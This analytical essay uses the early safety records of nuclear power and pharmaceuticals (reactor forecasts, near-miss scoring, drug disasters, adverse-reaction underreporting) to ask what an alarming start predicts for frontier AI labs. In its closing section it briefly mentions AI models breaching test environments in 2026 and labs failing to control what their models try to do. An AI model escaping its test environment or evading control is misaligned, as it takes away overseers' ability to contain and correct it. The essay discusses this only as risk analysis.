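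In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over regulating American reactors, published a more careful calculation. Its *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, took 60 people three years. The team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, worked out which combinations of failures could melt a core and how likely each one was. It estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 200 years in a country with 100 reactors. It put the average American's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion a year.

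American commercial reactors of the type in the study had then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that rules out only rates above about one in 67 per reactor-year, so the true rate could have been as much as 300 times the forecast. This record leaves out Fermi 1 because it was a different type of reactor.

The study's executive summary sounded more certain than the data allowed, according to an NRC history, and critics attacked the calculations so fiercely that the NRC set up an outside review in 1977. Two years later the core at Three Mile Island melted. If the forecast had been right, the chance of a core melting in the United States so soon after the study would have been about 1 percent.

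### Counting melted cores

The physicist Thomas Rose and the statistician Trevor Sweeting compared such forecasts with the worldwide record. In *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), they estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, more than five times the rate forecast in 1975. They give the details in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (2018), which counts four core melts in power reactors over 14,766 reactor-years. These occurred at Dumfries in Scotland (1967), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011).

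Four events are too few for a precise rate, and the count depends on debatable choices. A tsunami wrecked three reactors at Fukushima, but Rose and Sweeting count this as one accident because the failures had a single cause. At Dumfries only one of the reactor's many fuel channels was badly damaged, so others might leave that accident out. The table applies Rose and Sweeting's method to these alternative counts.

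| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years per melt | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Rose and Sweeting have it | 4 | 3,700 | 1,400 to 13,500 |
| With three accidents at Fukushima | 6 | 2,500 | 1,100 to 6,700 |
| Without Dumfries | 3 | 4,900 | 1,700 to 23,900 |

The forecast of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years lies outside the first two intervals but inside the third. Including or excluding a minor, little-known accident in Scotland can therefore change whether the record contradicts the forecast by the usual statistical test. The second row's interval is also too narrow, because it wrongly treats the three Fukushima reactors as independent.

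Rose and Sweeting left out several other accidents, including Windscale and Fermi 1, because the reactors were military or experimental. Counting them would also require counting the years that all such reactors had run. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, a rate between one in 5,000 and one in 2,000 reactor-years.

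Defenders of the forecasts can reasonably reply that WASH-1400 covered American water-cooled reactors, and that only two of the four accidents, Three Mile Island and Fukushima, involved reactors of that general type. At the forecast rate, the chance of two or more core melts in all 14,766 reactor-years would still be about 17 percent. That is an upper limit, since many of those years belonged to other designs.

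Some risk specialists add that most forecasts cover only faults that start inside a plant, so an accident caused by a tsunami doesn't prove them wrong. That defends the method, but people living near a reactor need to know the total risk, including from tsunamis.

No power reactor had a core melt in the decade after Fukushima. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, the chance of such a decade is about one in three, so it hardly helps to decide between their estimate and a more optimistic one.

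### Whether the industry learned

*Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, published by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, says that lessons from accidents lead to progressive improvement. If so, an accident rate averaged over sixty years overstates the present danger. Core melts are too rare to test this claim, so Rose and Sweeting used lists of less serious accidents.

The estimated accident rate fell from 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010, based on 99 accidents collected by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. Most of these accidents killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. The improvement was slow, given that operating experience had grown more than 150-fold. A shorter list from the *Guardian* newspaper showed no clear improvement.

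Both lists, like lists of AI failures, can make those who report more openly look worse. In Sovacool's data the United States has 54 accidents in 3,731 reactor-years and Russia has 2 in 947, so American reactors look about seven times as dangerous as Russian ones. (Chernobyl is counted under Ukraine.) Rose and Sweeting couldn't tell whether American plants had more accidents or just reported more of them. Better reporting probably explains much of the difference, since federal rules required companies to report accidents that did $50,000 of damage.

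Wheatley and colleagues found 174 events of all sizes. They tried to reduce the problem by looking mainly at events that cost at least $20 million, which are harder to overlook. The rate of these events fell from the 1970s, dropped significantly after Chernobyl, and then settled at 2 to 3 per 1,000 reactor-years.

The median cost of an expensive accident fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the worst accidents became much worse. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 percent of the total damage since 1946. Total risk therefore may not fall even when accidents become rarer or the typical accident becomes smaller.

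Estimates of how often the largest disasters happen are especially unstable. Wheatley and colleagues gave a 50 percent chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty". A year later, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley 2016) used 216 events and revised the estimate to 60 to 150 years.

### Scoring near misses

In 1978 the outside reviewers of WASH-1400 recommended analysing events that could have led to a serious accident. The NRC took up the idea after Three Mile Island and began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A precursor is a near miss that would have damaged the core if certain other things had also gone wrong. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts score them:

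1. Power companies must report certain failures to the NRC. A laboratory screens the reports and sets aside about 85 percent as minor.
2. An analyst takes a computer model of the plant and enters what actually failed.
3. The model gives the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and let the core be damaged.
4. If a fault has only weakened the plant, without causing an emergency, the analyst calculates how much it raised that probability while it lasted.
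5. A second analyst checks the work, and the company has 30 days to comment on any precursor.

An event usually counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if its score is at least one in a thousand.

Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once every 20 years on average, and one of its two backup generators is found to have been out of order for three months. The chance of a power cut in those months was about 1 in 80. If the other generator fails 1 time in 50, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in 1 case in 10, the chance of core damage was about 25 in a million. With both generators available, it would have been about 0.5 in a million. The fault's score is the difference, 24.5 in a million, which makes it a precursor but not a significant one.

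In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracks and eaten a hole in the reactor's thick steel lid. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the pressure. If it had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency cooling, but debris could have clogged the drain that supplied the water, and the pumps also had a weakness. The NRC scored these problems together at 6 in 1,000.

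Nobody was hurt at Davis-Besse, so a list of disasters would leave it out. Scoring near misses uses much more of the record. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, started with about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, 52 of them significant. A count of American commercial core melts in the same years would include only Three Mile Island.

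Analysts can also add up the scores. Ten near misses that each had a one in ten chance of ending in core damage would, on average, produce one damaged core. The next table adds up the scores of the significant precursors in the NRC's 2024 list, which has somewhat fewer precursors for the 1970s than the original study. The table excludes Three Mile Island because that accident damaged the core.

| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of their scores |
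|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 41 | 1.0 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 | 0.044 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 | 0.011 |
| 2000–2023 | 1 | 0.006 |

The near misses of the first period would, on average, have produced about one damaged core, in addition to the one at Three Mile Island. So the United States was neither especially lucky nor especially unlucky to have had one such accident by 1979. Most of the sum comes from the fire at Browns Ferry, which scored 0.4, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco, in California, which scored 0.3.

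The sum fell by more than 95 percent in the 1980s, though the country had more reactors by then. This is the best evidence in the American record that operators and regulators learned quickly after Three Mile Island. Some of the fall may come from a change in method, because the NRC used simpler calculations until 1992 that may have exaggerated some early scores. But its early screening rules also missed many smaller failures, so the true number of precursors in the 1970s and 1980s was probably higher than recorded.

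The accuracy of the scores also depends on the reports and the models. Minarick and Kukielka estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 34 times the core-melt rate in WASH-1400. Severe damage doesn't always mean melting, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The head of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory centre that ran the study warned in the preface that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high. Most of the NRC's models still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks separately.

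An event with a low score can also hold an important lesson. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island. The event scores only 1 in 1,000, but the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, as the crew at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo urging clearer instructions for operators, but the company had not passed the warning on by the time the core at Three Mile Island melted.

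Precursors can help identify a badly run plant before it has a disaster. Davis-Besse had 7 of the 57 significant precursors on the NRC's list, while the average plant had fewer than one. Three of the seven came in its first months of operation, but seven is far too many to be chance alone. In 2006 the plant's operator admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the reactor lid.

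### Confidential ratings

The power companies founded their own watchdog, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, after learning that an accident at one company could turn the public against all of them. INPO's inspectors, some of them on loan from other power companies, visit each plant roughly every two years and rate it from 1 (the best) to 5. The heads of the companies hear how their plants compare, and insurers can charge more for a poor rating, but the public doesn't see the ratings.

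Secrecy makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, much as anonymity does for pilots. It also prevents outsiders from using INPO's findings to judge an operator. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years. After a campaign group sued to see reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them.

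American plants clearly became safer after 1979, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and companies built full-scale simulators to train their operators. The NRC's precursor scores are public, so outsiders can at least check the trend without relying on INPO.

### Deaths per unit of energy

Defenders of nuclear power often point out that it has killed far fewer people than coal per unit of electricity. By Rose and Sweeting's figures, nuclear plants had generated about 77,500 terawatt-hours by the end of 2015. (One terawatt-hour is roughly a year's electricity for 100,000 American homes.) Most of the deaths from nuclear power come from Chernobyl and the stress of the Fukushima evacuation, which Japanese authorities blame for about 2,300 deaths.

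Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll vary widely. If we count only the roughly 50 deaths most directly linked to the accident, nuclear power's death rate is about 0.03 per terawatt-hour. A United Nations-backed estimate of up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people raises the rate to 0.08, and an estimate of 16,000 across Europe raises it to about 0.24. These figures leave out deaths from uranium mining and ordinary workplace accidents. A common estimate for coal is about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, which is far higher than any of these rates for nuclear power.

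Nuclear power's low average death rate is a strong argument for choosing it over coal, but weak evidence that its operators were careful. Coal kills mainly through smoke from plants working as intended, so even a careless nuclear operator could easily do better. The average also combines every operator in the world, so it can't be used to tell good operators from bad ones. Strong containment buildings and luck also keep the death toll down, and it doesn't include failures that killed no one, such as the hole in the lid of Davis-Besse's reactor.

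## The early safety record of pharmaceuticals

The harm done by a drug can be harder to recognise than a plane crash or a reactor meltdown, because many of the people who take the drug are already ill. If a patient with a bad infection dies, the doctor may well blame the infection. In the three most famous early drug disasters, the injuries were unusual or came soon after the dose, which helped doctors trace them to the drug.

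### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide cured streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell it as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze, and its laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that nobody at the company tested whether the mixture was poisonous, although medical journals had reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

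The elixir killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. About 350 people had taken it, so roughly three in ten died. Massengill had distributed 240 gallons, and inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other officials recovered all but about six. At the same death rate per gallon, the recovered gallons would have killed more than 4,000 people. Doctors would have raised the alarm before patients drank it all, but the recall still probably prevented more deaths than the elixir caused.

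The search for the bottles also showed how unreliable self-reporting can be. A South Carolina doctor told an inspector that he had given the elixir to five patients and that none had died, but four had. A druggist in Georgia mentioned only one customer, who was well, but the inspector listened to local gossip and found two more who had died.

Massengill's owner said of the deaths, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." He was nearly right under the law in 1937, which let companies sell poisonous drugs. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. But the company was plainly careless, because a few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger. A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. It passed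 in June 1938, and from then on companies had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

Other companies had also sold harmful drugs. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, cited dinitrophenol, which had killed and blinded people, cinchophen, which damaged the liver, and harmful thyroid and radium preparations. But Campbell was campaigning for the bill, so he had a strong reason to pick the worst cases. He did not say how many new medicines companies had launched without safety tests, or how many of those had done no harm.

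### Cutter and its competitors

The polio vaccine of 1955 is a much better test of whether a notorious company was typical, because several companies made the same product by the same process at the same time, and the government counted how many people received each company's vaccine.

Jonas Salk's vaccine contained poliovirus that manufacturers had made harmless with formaldehyde. On 12 April 1955, the day the results of a large field trial came out, the government licensed six manufacturers. Within two weeks, doctors reported polio in children who had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories of California, and on 27 April Cutter recalled it. Some of the vaccine contained live virus. The table gives the count to 21 May from the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955). The last two columns cover only children vaccinated in school clinics, and the expected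 cases are based on typical polio rates in the same areas over the previous five years.

| Manufacturer | People vaccinated | Polio cases | Cases per 100,000 | Cases in school clinics | Expected cases there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter | 409,000 | 69 | 17 | 35 | 5 |
| Eli Lilly | 2,514,000 | 29 | 1.2 | 29 | 24 |
| Wyeth | 776,000 | 11 | 1.4 | 11 | 2 |
| Parke-Davis | 1,234,000 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
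| Pitman-Moore | 461,000 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |

Cutter's vaccine went to 8 percent of the people vaccinated but accounted for 61 percent of the cases. Recipients of three competitors' vaccines had about as many cases as one would expect from ordinary polio. Where paralysis began also pointed to the vaccine, since 43 of the 55 paralysed Cutter patients with full records first lost movement in the injected limb, compared with one in ten of Lilly's. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, put the final toll at 164 people severely paralysed and 10 dead, including people who caught the virus from vaccinated children.

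If the expected number of polio cases for Wyeth was exactly 2, the Poisson probability of 11 or more is about 1 in 120,000. But polio rates vary greatly from year to year, and if the expected number was 5, the probability rises to about 1 in 70. The Public Health Service called the evidence suggestive but inconclusive, and Wyeth withdrew what was left of one batch. Dhawan and colleagues write that Wyeth's vaccine caused 37 cases and that the report on them stayed confidential. Their account relies on later histories, but it fits the early figures. At least one of the five manufacturers released dangerous vaccine, and probably two did, though most people remember only one.

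When investigators examined all the manufacturers' records, they found that the underlying fault was even more common. Live virus had "not infrequently" survived past the point at which the process should have killed it. The government hadn't known this because companies had to submit records only for the batches they wanted to sell and didn't report the ones they had thrown away, so regulators saw the successes but not the number of attempts. The government had some warning, though. In March 1954, two of the first six experimental batches it tested had contained live virus, and the manufacturers' own tests had caught two more.

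The successful field trial was weaker evidence about Cutter than it seemed. To reduce variation, its organisers had used vaccine only from Lilly and Parke-Davis, the two largest producers. Three laboratories had tested the trial vaccine, but in 1955 the government released most batches after reading the manufacturer's paperwork. It had completed its own tissue-culture tests on only about half.

Cutter had done what the licensing authority required of it. In the first lawsuit, a jury found that the company had not been negligent but held it liable anyway, because it had sold a vaccine that gave children polio. Treanor (2006), reviewing Paul Offit's book *The Cutter Incident*, attributes the outbreak to several causes, including a process that the manufacturers didn't fully understand. So Cutter did an unusual amount of harm because of a much more common weakness. After the outbreak, the government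 required more sensitive tests at two points in production, sent scientists into the factories and set up a permanent unit to track polio cases.

Fame is also a poor guide to the size of a disaster. In 1942 the American military gave soldiers a yellow fever vaccine containing serum from people with hepatitis. The vaccine infected 330,000 soldiers and killed 62, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Pandemic Flu, the Cutter Incident and Vaccine Liability*. Far fewer people have heard of this incident than of Cutter, though it killed six times as many.

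### Thalidomide and Frances Kelsey

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative, and later as a treatment for morning sickness. Its animal tests showed that the drug made animals sleepy and that even large doses rarely killed them, but they could not show what the drug did to an unborn child. According to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, the company relied on these tests when it printed leaflets in 1956 that recommended the drug for a long list of complaints and for use by pregnant women.

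The first public warning about thalidomide came from Leslie Florence, a British doctor. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that Florence wrote to a medical journal about patients who had developed tingling in their feet and hands after taking the drug for months. In November 1961 the German physician Widukind Lenz connected the drug with a different harm, babies born without arms or legs, and its manufacturer, Grünenthal, withdrew it. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* reports that thalidomide had harmed about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide.

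Doctors could trace the harm to thalidomide because such malformations were otherwise so rare. If the drug had instead caused a small increase in miscarriages, it might have stayed on sale for many more years. Nobody can calculate the risk per pregnancy from the sales records, because companies also handed out free samples. *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* concludes that the number of women who took the drug will never be known.

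Thalidomide reached 46 countries, often through distributors such as Distillers in Britain. The distributors mostly relied on the same tests, so their mistakes were not independent, though each could have asked for better evidence. Smith, Kline & French, an American company, tried the drug on patients in the 1950s and decided not to sell it, so histories of the disaster seldom mention the company.

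Another American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Under the 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency, objected that the safety data were inadequate and kept sending the application back. Accounts differ on how much she foresaw. *Thalidomide-Revisited* attributes the refusal to the reports of nerve damage, while *Safety in treatment* credits her with correctly suspecting birth defects. Both are partly right, because she learned of the nerve damage first and it led her to ask what the drug might do to a foetus.

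This is one of the few averted problems whose size outsiders can estimate, because other countries sold the drug. West Germany had about 100 affected births for every month it was on sale, and the United States had a little over three times the population. If Kelsey had let the 60 days run out, Americans could have bought thalidomide for about a year before Lenz's warning. At the German rate, that would have meant nearly 4,000 harmed children. The number could easily have been half that or less, since most countries used the drug less than West Germany did. The United States had 17 confirmed cases, mostly because Richardson-Merrell had already given tablets to more than a thousand doctors for what it called trials.

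Kelsey is herself a selected example. People remember her because the drug she delayed turned out to be disastrous, but nobody has a list of reviewers who delayed harmless or useful drugs for equally sound reasons. Her decision shows that caution can prevent enormous harm, but not how often it does.

Congress responded with the Drug Amendments of 1962, another bill that had stalled until a disaster. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they needed the FDA's approval to sell it. Previously, they could sell a drug if the FDA didn't object.

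### How many reactions go unreported

After thalidomide, governments set up spontaneous reporting systems, which let doctors, pharmacists or patients tell the authorities when they suspect that a drug has hurt someone. Britain's began in 1964. These systems are good at catching rare and striking injuries but poor at measuring risk, because the reports don't show how many people took the drug or how many injuries went unreported. Some reports also concern illnesses that the drug didn't cause.

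Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for adverse reactions, then checked how many had reached the official system. In the median study, 94 percent of the reactions had gone unreported. For serious reactions, the median was 80 percent in general practice and 95 percent in hospitals.

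If 94 percent of reactions go unreported, each report stands for about 17 reactions. Multiplying every count by 17 would be unreliable, because the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent unreported, or about 6 to 50 reactions per report. Even severe and obvious injuries can go mostly unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin come away, is often fatal. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a study of 674 Canadian episodes, of which 4 percent were reported to the national monitoring programme.

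Later research has not settled how many adverse drug reactions go unreported. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, published in 2026, still describes the extent as unknown and relies on an estimate from 2006. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) studied why professionals don't report reactions in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*. An earlier review had strongly linked underreporting to professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Because of underreporting, raw totals make drugs look safer than they are, by a factor that varies from drug to drug.

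### Drugs in the news

Publicity can also increase the number of reports. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, moved production for New Zealand to another factory. The new tablets looked different and had different inactive ingredients, but the same active ingredient. New Zealand's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about Eltroxin in 30 years. In the next 18 months it received more than 1,400, as Faasse, Cundy and Petrie describe in *Thyroxine* (2009). The yearly rate rose about 2,000-fold.

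The tablets hadn't become 2,000 times as dangerous. Some patients may have absorbed the new version differently and needed a different dose, so part of the increase could have reflected real problems. But the surge followed heavy press and television coverage, and Faasse and colleagues later found that reports rose most for the symptoms television had mentioned. Patients who already had headaches or tiredness now had a reason to blame the tablets and somewhere to report their symptoms.

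Such effects are hard to remove from the data. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* compared 20,854 German reports with prescription figures, a better denominator than most studies have. It still lists media attention, changes in the law and greater interest in new drugs as influences that nobody can separate. In Europe's main database, reports grew after 2012 largely because new rules brought in more minor complaints from patients. A drug may therefore have many reports because it is dangerous, or because it is well known, new or easy to report.

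### Problems found after approval

Regulators' formal actions are less sensitive to publicity than reports are, and they can be divided by the number of drugs approved to give a rate. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counts three kinds of event: withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and FDA safety announcements.

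By early 2017, 71 of the drugs, or 32 percent, had had at least one such event. There were 61 boxed warnings and 59 announcements but only 3 withdrawals. Even in a mature industry with compulsory trials and a powerful regulator, it is therefore normal for about a third of new products to have a notable risk that nobody flagged at approval. Listing 71 troubled drugs from one decade as evidence that the companies or the FDA were unusually careless would be misleading, and so would mentioning only the 3 withdrawals, about 1 percent of the drugs.

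Haste seems to matter. Drugs that went through accelerated approval, which relies on early signs of benefit, had about twice the rate of safety events, and so did drugs approved just before a regulatory deadline. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate, perhaps because easy decisions are quick. The median time to a first event was 4.2 years, so any count of events among recently approved drugs will be too low.

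The base rate also depends heavily on what counts as a problem. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found a safety action for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69 percent. Most of these actions were ordinary label additions, which Downing and colleagues didn't count. Only 6 of the 52 drugs got a new boxed warning.

Lists of removed drugs are an even worse guide to safety. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026, but companies stopped selling many of them for business reasons. One manufacturer dropped the anaesthetic thiopental because prisons were using it for executions. Bindel and Seifert also warn that widely used drugs may appear on the list partly because so many people took them.

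### What the Vioxx lawsuits revealed

The painkiller Vioxx was one of those widely used drugs, and millions of people had taken it since 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 after a company trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Bindel and Seifert mistakenly class it among drugs that the FDA banned. Spontaneous reports were poorly suited to detecting this risk because heart attacks are common in older people with arthritis, and a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect a painkiller.

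Tens of thousands of patients and relatives sued Merck over Vioxx, and the courts made the company hand over internal files. Bruce Psaty, a physician and epidemiologist, and Richard Kronmal, a biostatistician, used some of them in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment* (2008). In April 2001, Merck's own analysis of two trials had found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo. That July the company sent the FDA a different analysis, which left out many deaths that occurred after patients had stopped taking the drug and counted 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on the placebo. No reporting system held the April figures. Merck disputed the criticism and said it had acted properly. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims, without admitting fault.

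Lawyers, like people who leak from AI labs, choose what outsiders see. The plaintiffs' lawyers could search millions of pages for the most damaging ones, and Psaty and Kronmal had worked as consultants for that side. An embarrassing email found this way is weak evidence of how a company usually behaves. The death counts are much stronger evidence, because they cover every patient in the two trials and anyone can compare the two analyses, but they come from only one company. Courts open a company's files after its product has hurt enough people to make a lawsuit worthwhile, so nobody knows how many similar analyses are in the files of companies that were never sued.

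## What the three histories can show about AI labs

Aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals all had many alarming failures in their early decades and later became much safer. A defender of the AI labs can take some hope from that. The table compares frontier AI with each industry at a time when its failures were in the news. The dates for the three older industries refer to the United States, and "no data" means nobody has measured that item for AI.

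| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Pharmaceuticals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at comparison | 27 years (first powered flight in 1903 to 1930) | 22 years (first full-scale power plant in 1957 to Three Mile Island) | 38 years (aspirin in 1899 to the elixir of 1937) | 4 years (ChatGPT in 2022 to 2026) |
| Unit of exposure | Miles, flights or boardings | Reactor-years | Patients treated | Conversations or test runs; no data for the whole industry |
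| Largest plausible single loss | Hundreds of deaths | Thousands of deaths and an evacuated region | Hundreds of thousands of people harmed | No data; some experts fear human extinction |
| Who investigated failures | The operators, then a federal department | Operators and government agencies | Doctors and health officials | Mostly the labs themselves |
| When outside rules arrived | 1926 | 1954, before the first power plant opened | 1906 for labels, 1938 for safety | 2023 in China, later in the EU and California |
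| Whether anyone collected near misses | From 1976 | After 1979 | Mostly not, though doctors reported suspected injuries from the 1960s | A few labs and outside groups; no data for the whole industry |

AI became subject to outside rules early. According to Wei and Heim, China's rules took effect in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and required companies to report illegal content to the government and give users a way to report problems. AI is much further behind in recording near misses. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from health care that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, so an industry that records only harm may lose most of its evidence. Without exposure figures, nobody can say whether using frontier AI in 2026 is more or less dangerous than flying was in 1930.

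### What an alarming start predicts

The hopeful argument is that a frightening early record is weak evidence of lasting failure, because industries that became safe had one too. Suppose that 90 percent of industries that eventually become safe start with such a record, and that every industry that stays dangerous does. The record is then only about 1.1 times as likely in an industry that will stay dangerous as in one that will become safe, so it should barely change anyone's forecast.

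This argument is sound, but it gives no reason to expect success. Most concert pianists played badly when they were five, so playing badly at that age is weak evidence against a concert career. Yet very few children who play badly at five go on to have one.

The three industries also had to change to become safe, and many of their reforms, such as the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, followed disasters. These disasters were survivable, in that they left people to investigate them and an industry to reform. Most of the reforms would have been unnecessary if the early companies had been careful enough. The histories are therefore good evidence that careless industries can improve, but they give little reason to think that the early companies took enough care.

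Improvement didn't always need outside pressure. The air mail service became much safer before federal law required any pilot to hold a licence, but it was a government service, and it learned from the deaths of its own pilots.

More recent evidence suggests that outside rules can help. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some of the laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by about 13 percent.

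Successful institutions can be hard to copy, though. American railways have a scheme modelled on the one for pilots, and NASA runs both, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Wei and Heim think AI developers may be just as reluctant, because they compete fiercely and already keep many technical details to themselves.

### Airships, asbestos, leaded petrol and wiring

Aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals are all industries that have survived, so choosing them introduces a selection effect. Similarly, someone who interviews only the owners of restaurants that have lasted twenty years will hear many stories of terrible first months that ended well, but none from owners who went bankrupt. Four other technologies give a more mixed picture.

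| Technology | Early record | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger airships | German airships carried more than 10,000 paying passengers before the First World War without killing one | The British R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people, and the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, killing 36. Passenger services then ended |
| Asbestos | Few sudden accidents, though a British factory inspector warned about the dust in 1898 | Many countries banned it, but the World Health Organization still blames it for more than 200,000 deaths a year |
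| Leaded petrol | Poisoning killed five workers at a New Jersey plant in October 1924 | Companies suspended sales, then resumed them in 1926. The last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021 |
| Electric wiring | Overhead wires killed several people in New York in the late 1880s | Insurers backed a testing laboratory from 1894, a national code followed in 1897, and wiring became much safer |

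Electric wiring fits the hopeful pattern better than airships do. German passenger airships had an excellent record until the *Hindenburg* accident, and the industry never recovered. The accident was only part of the reason for that, since faster aeroplanes would probably have replaced airships anyway.

Asbestos would hardly have appeared on an early list of disasters, because the cancers its dust causes usually take decades to develop. Its early record made it look far safer than it was. A short list of failures is therefore also weak evidence of safety, especially when the harm is slow to appear.

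Leaded petrol is the most worrying of the four. The deaths in 1924 were sudden and public, and manufacturers responded by making their factories safer, but the fuel went on poisoning people through car exhaust for decades. An AI lab could similarly secure its test environments after the breaches of 2026, and so have fewer failures on its record, without learning to control what its models try to do.

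The three surviving industries alone give a record of three successes out of three. Adding these four makes it four out of seven. That isn't a base rate either, since someone else could pick seven other technologies and get a different score. But it does weaken the conclusion from "dangerous young industries become safe" to "some dangerous young industries become safe". Counting only the survivors makes the labs' prospects look better than the evidence warrants.

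The difference probably depends on whether engineers could remove the danger and keep the product. They could insulate a wire, but they couldn't make leaded petrol safe without taking out the lead. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence built with current methods is like leaded petrol, while the labs are betting that it is more like wiring. The early failures of other industries can't show who is right, because that depends on how AI works.

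The most extreme form of survivorship concerns humanity itself. No technology has wiped out the human race, but people alive today would see that same record whether the past risk had been large or small, because nobody would have survived an extinction to observe it. An accident that killed a tenth of the world's population, however, would have left witnesses. No technology has caused such an accident, which is some evidence against very large risks from the technologies of the past.

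### Which industries to count

Picking a fair set of industries is a reference class problem. Any case belongs to many groups with different base rates, and you can't tell from the rates which group to use. Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance that a lab's next model will turn out to have a serious fault that nobody flagged before release. For approved drugs, the rate ranges from about 1 percent, if only safety withdrawals count, to 69 percent for some cancer drugs, if ordinary label changes count too. A model is also software, and hardly any software is free of faults.

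Philosophers usually treated this as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that rival accounts of probability, including several based on degrees of belief, have their own versions of it. His partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance of a serious fault given that the product is a drug and the chance given that it is software are then separate figures, and both can be correct. But Hájek concedes that someone making a decision still doesn't know which figure to use.

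Frontier AI labs resemble one another more than they resemble drug companies, but there are only a few of them and their history is short. A broader group, such as "new technologies", has many cases, but most have little in common with AI. A reasonable compromise is to try several groups and see how much the answer changes. If it ranges from 1 to 69 percent, the base rate is of very little use.

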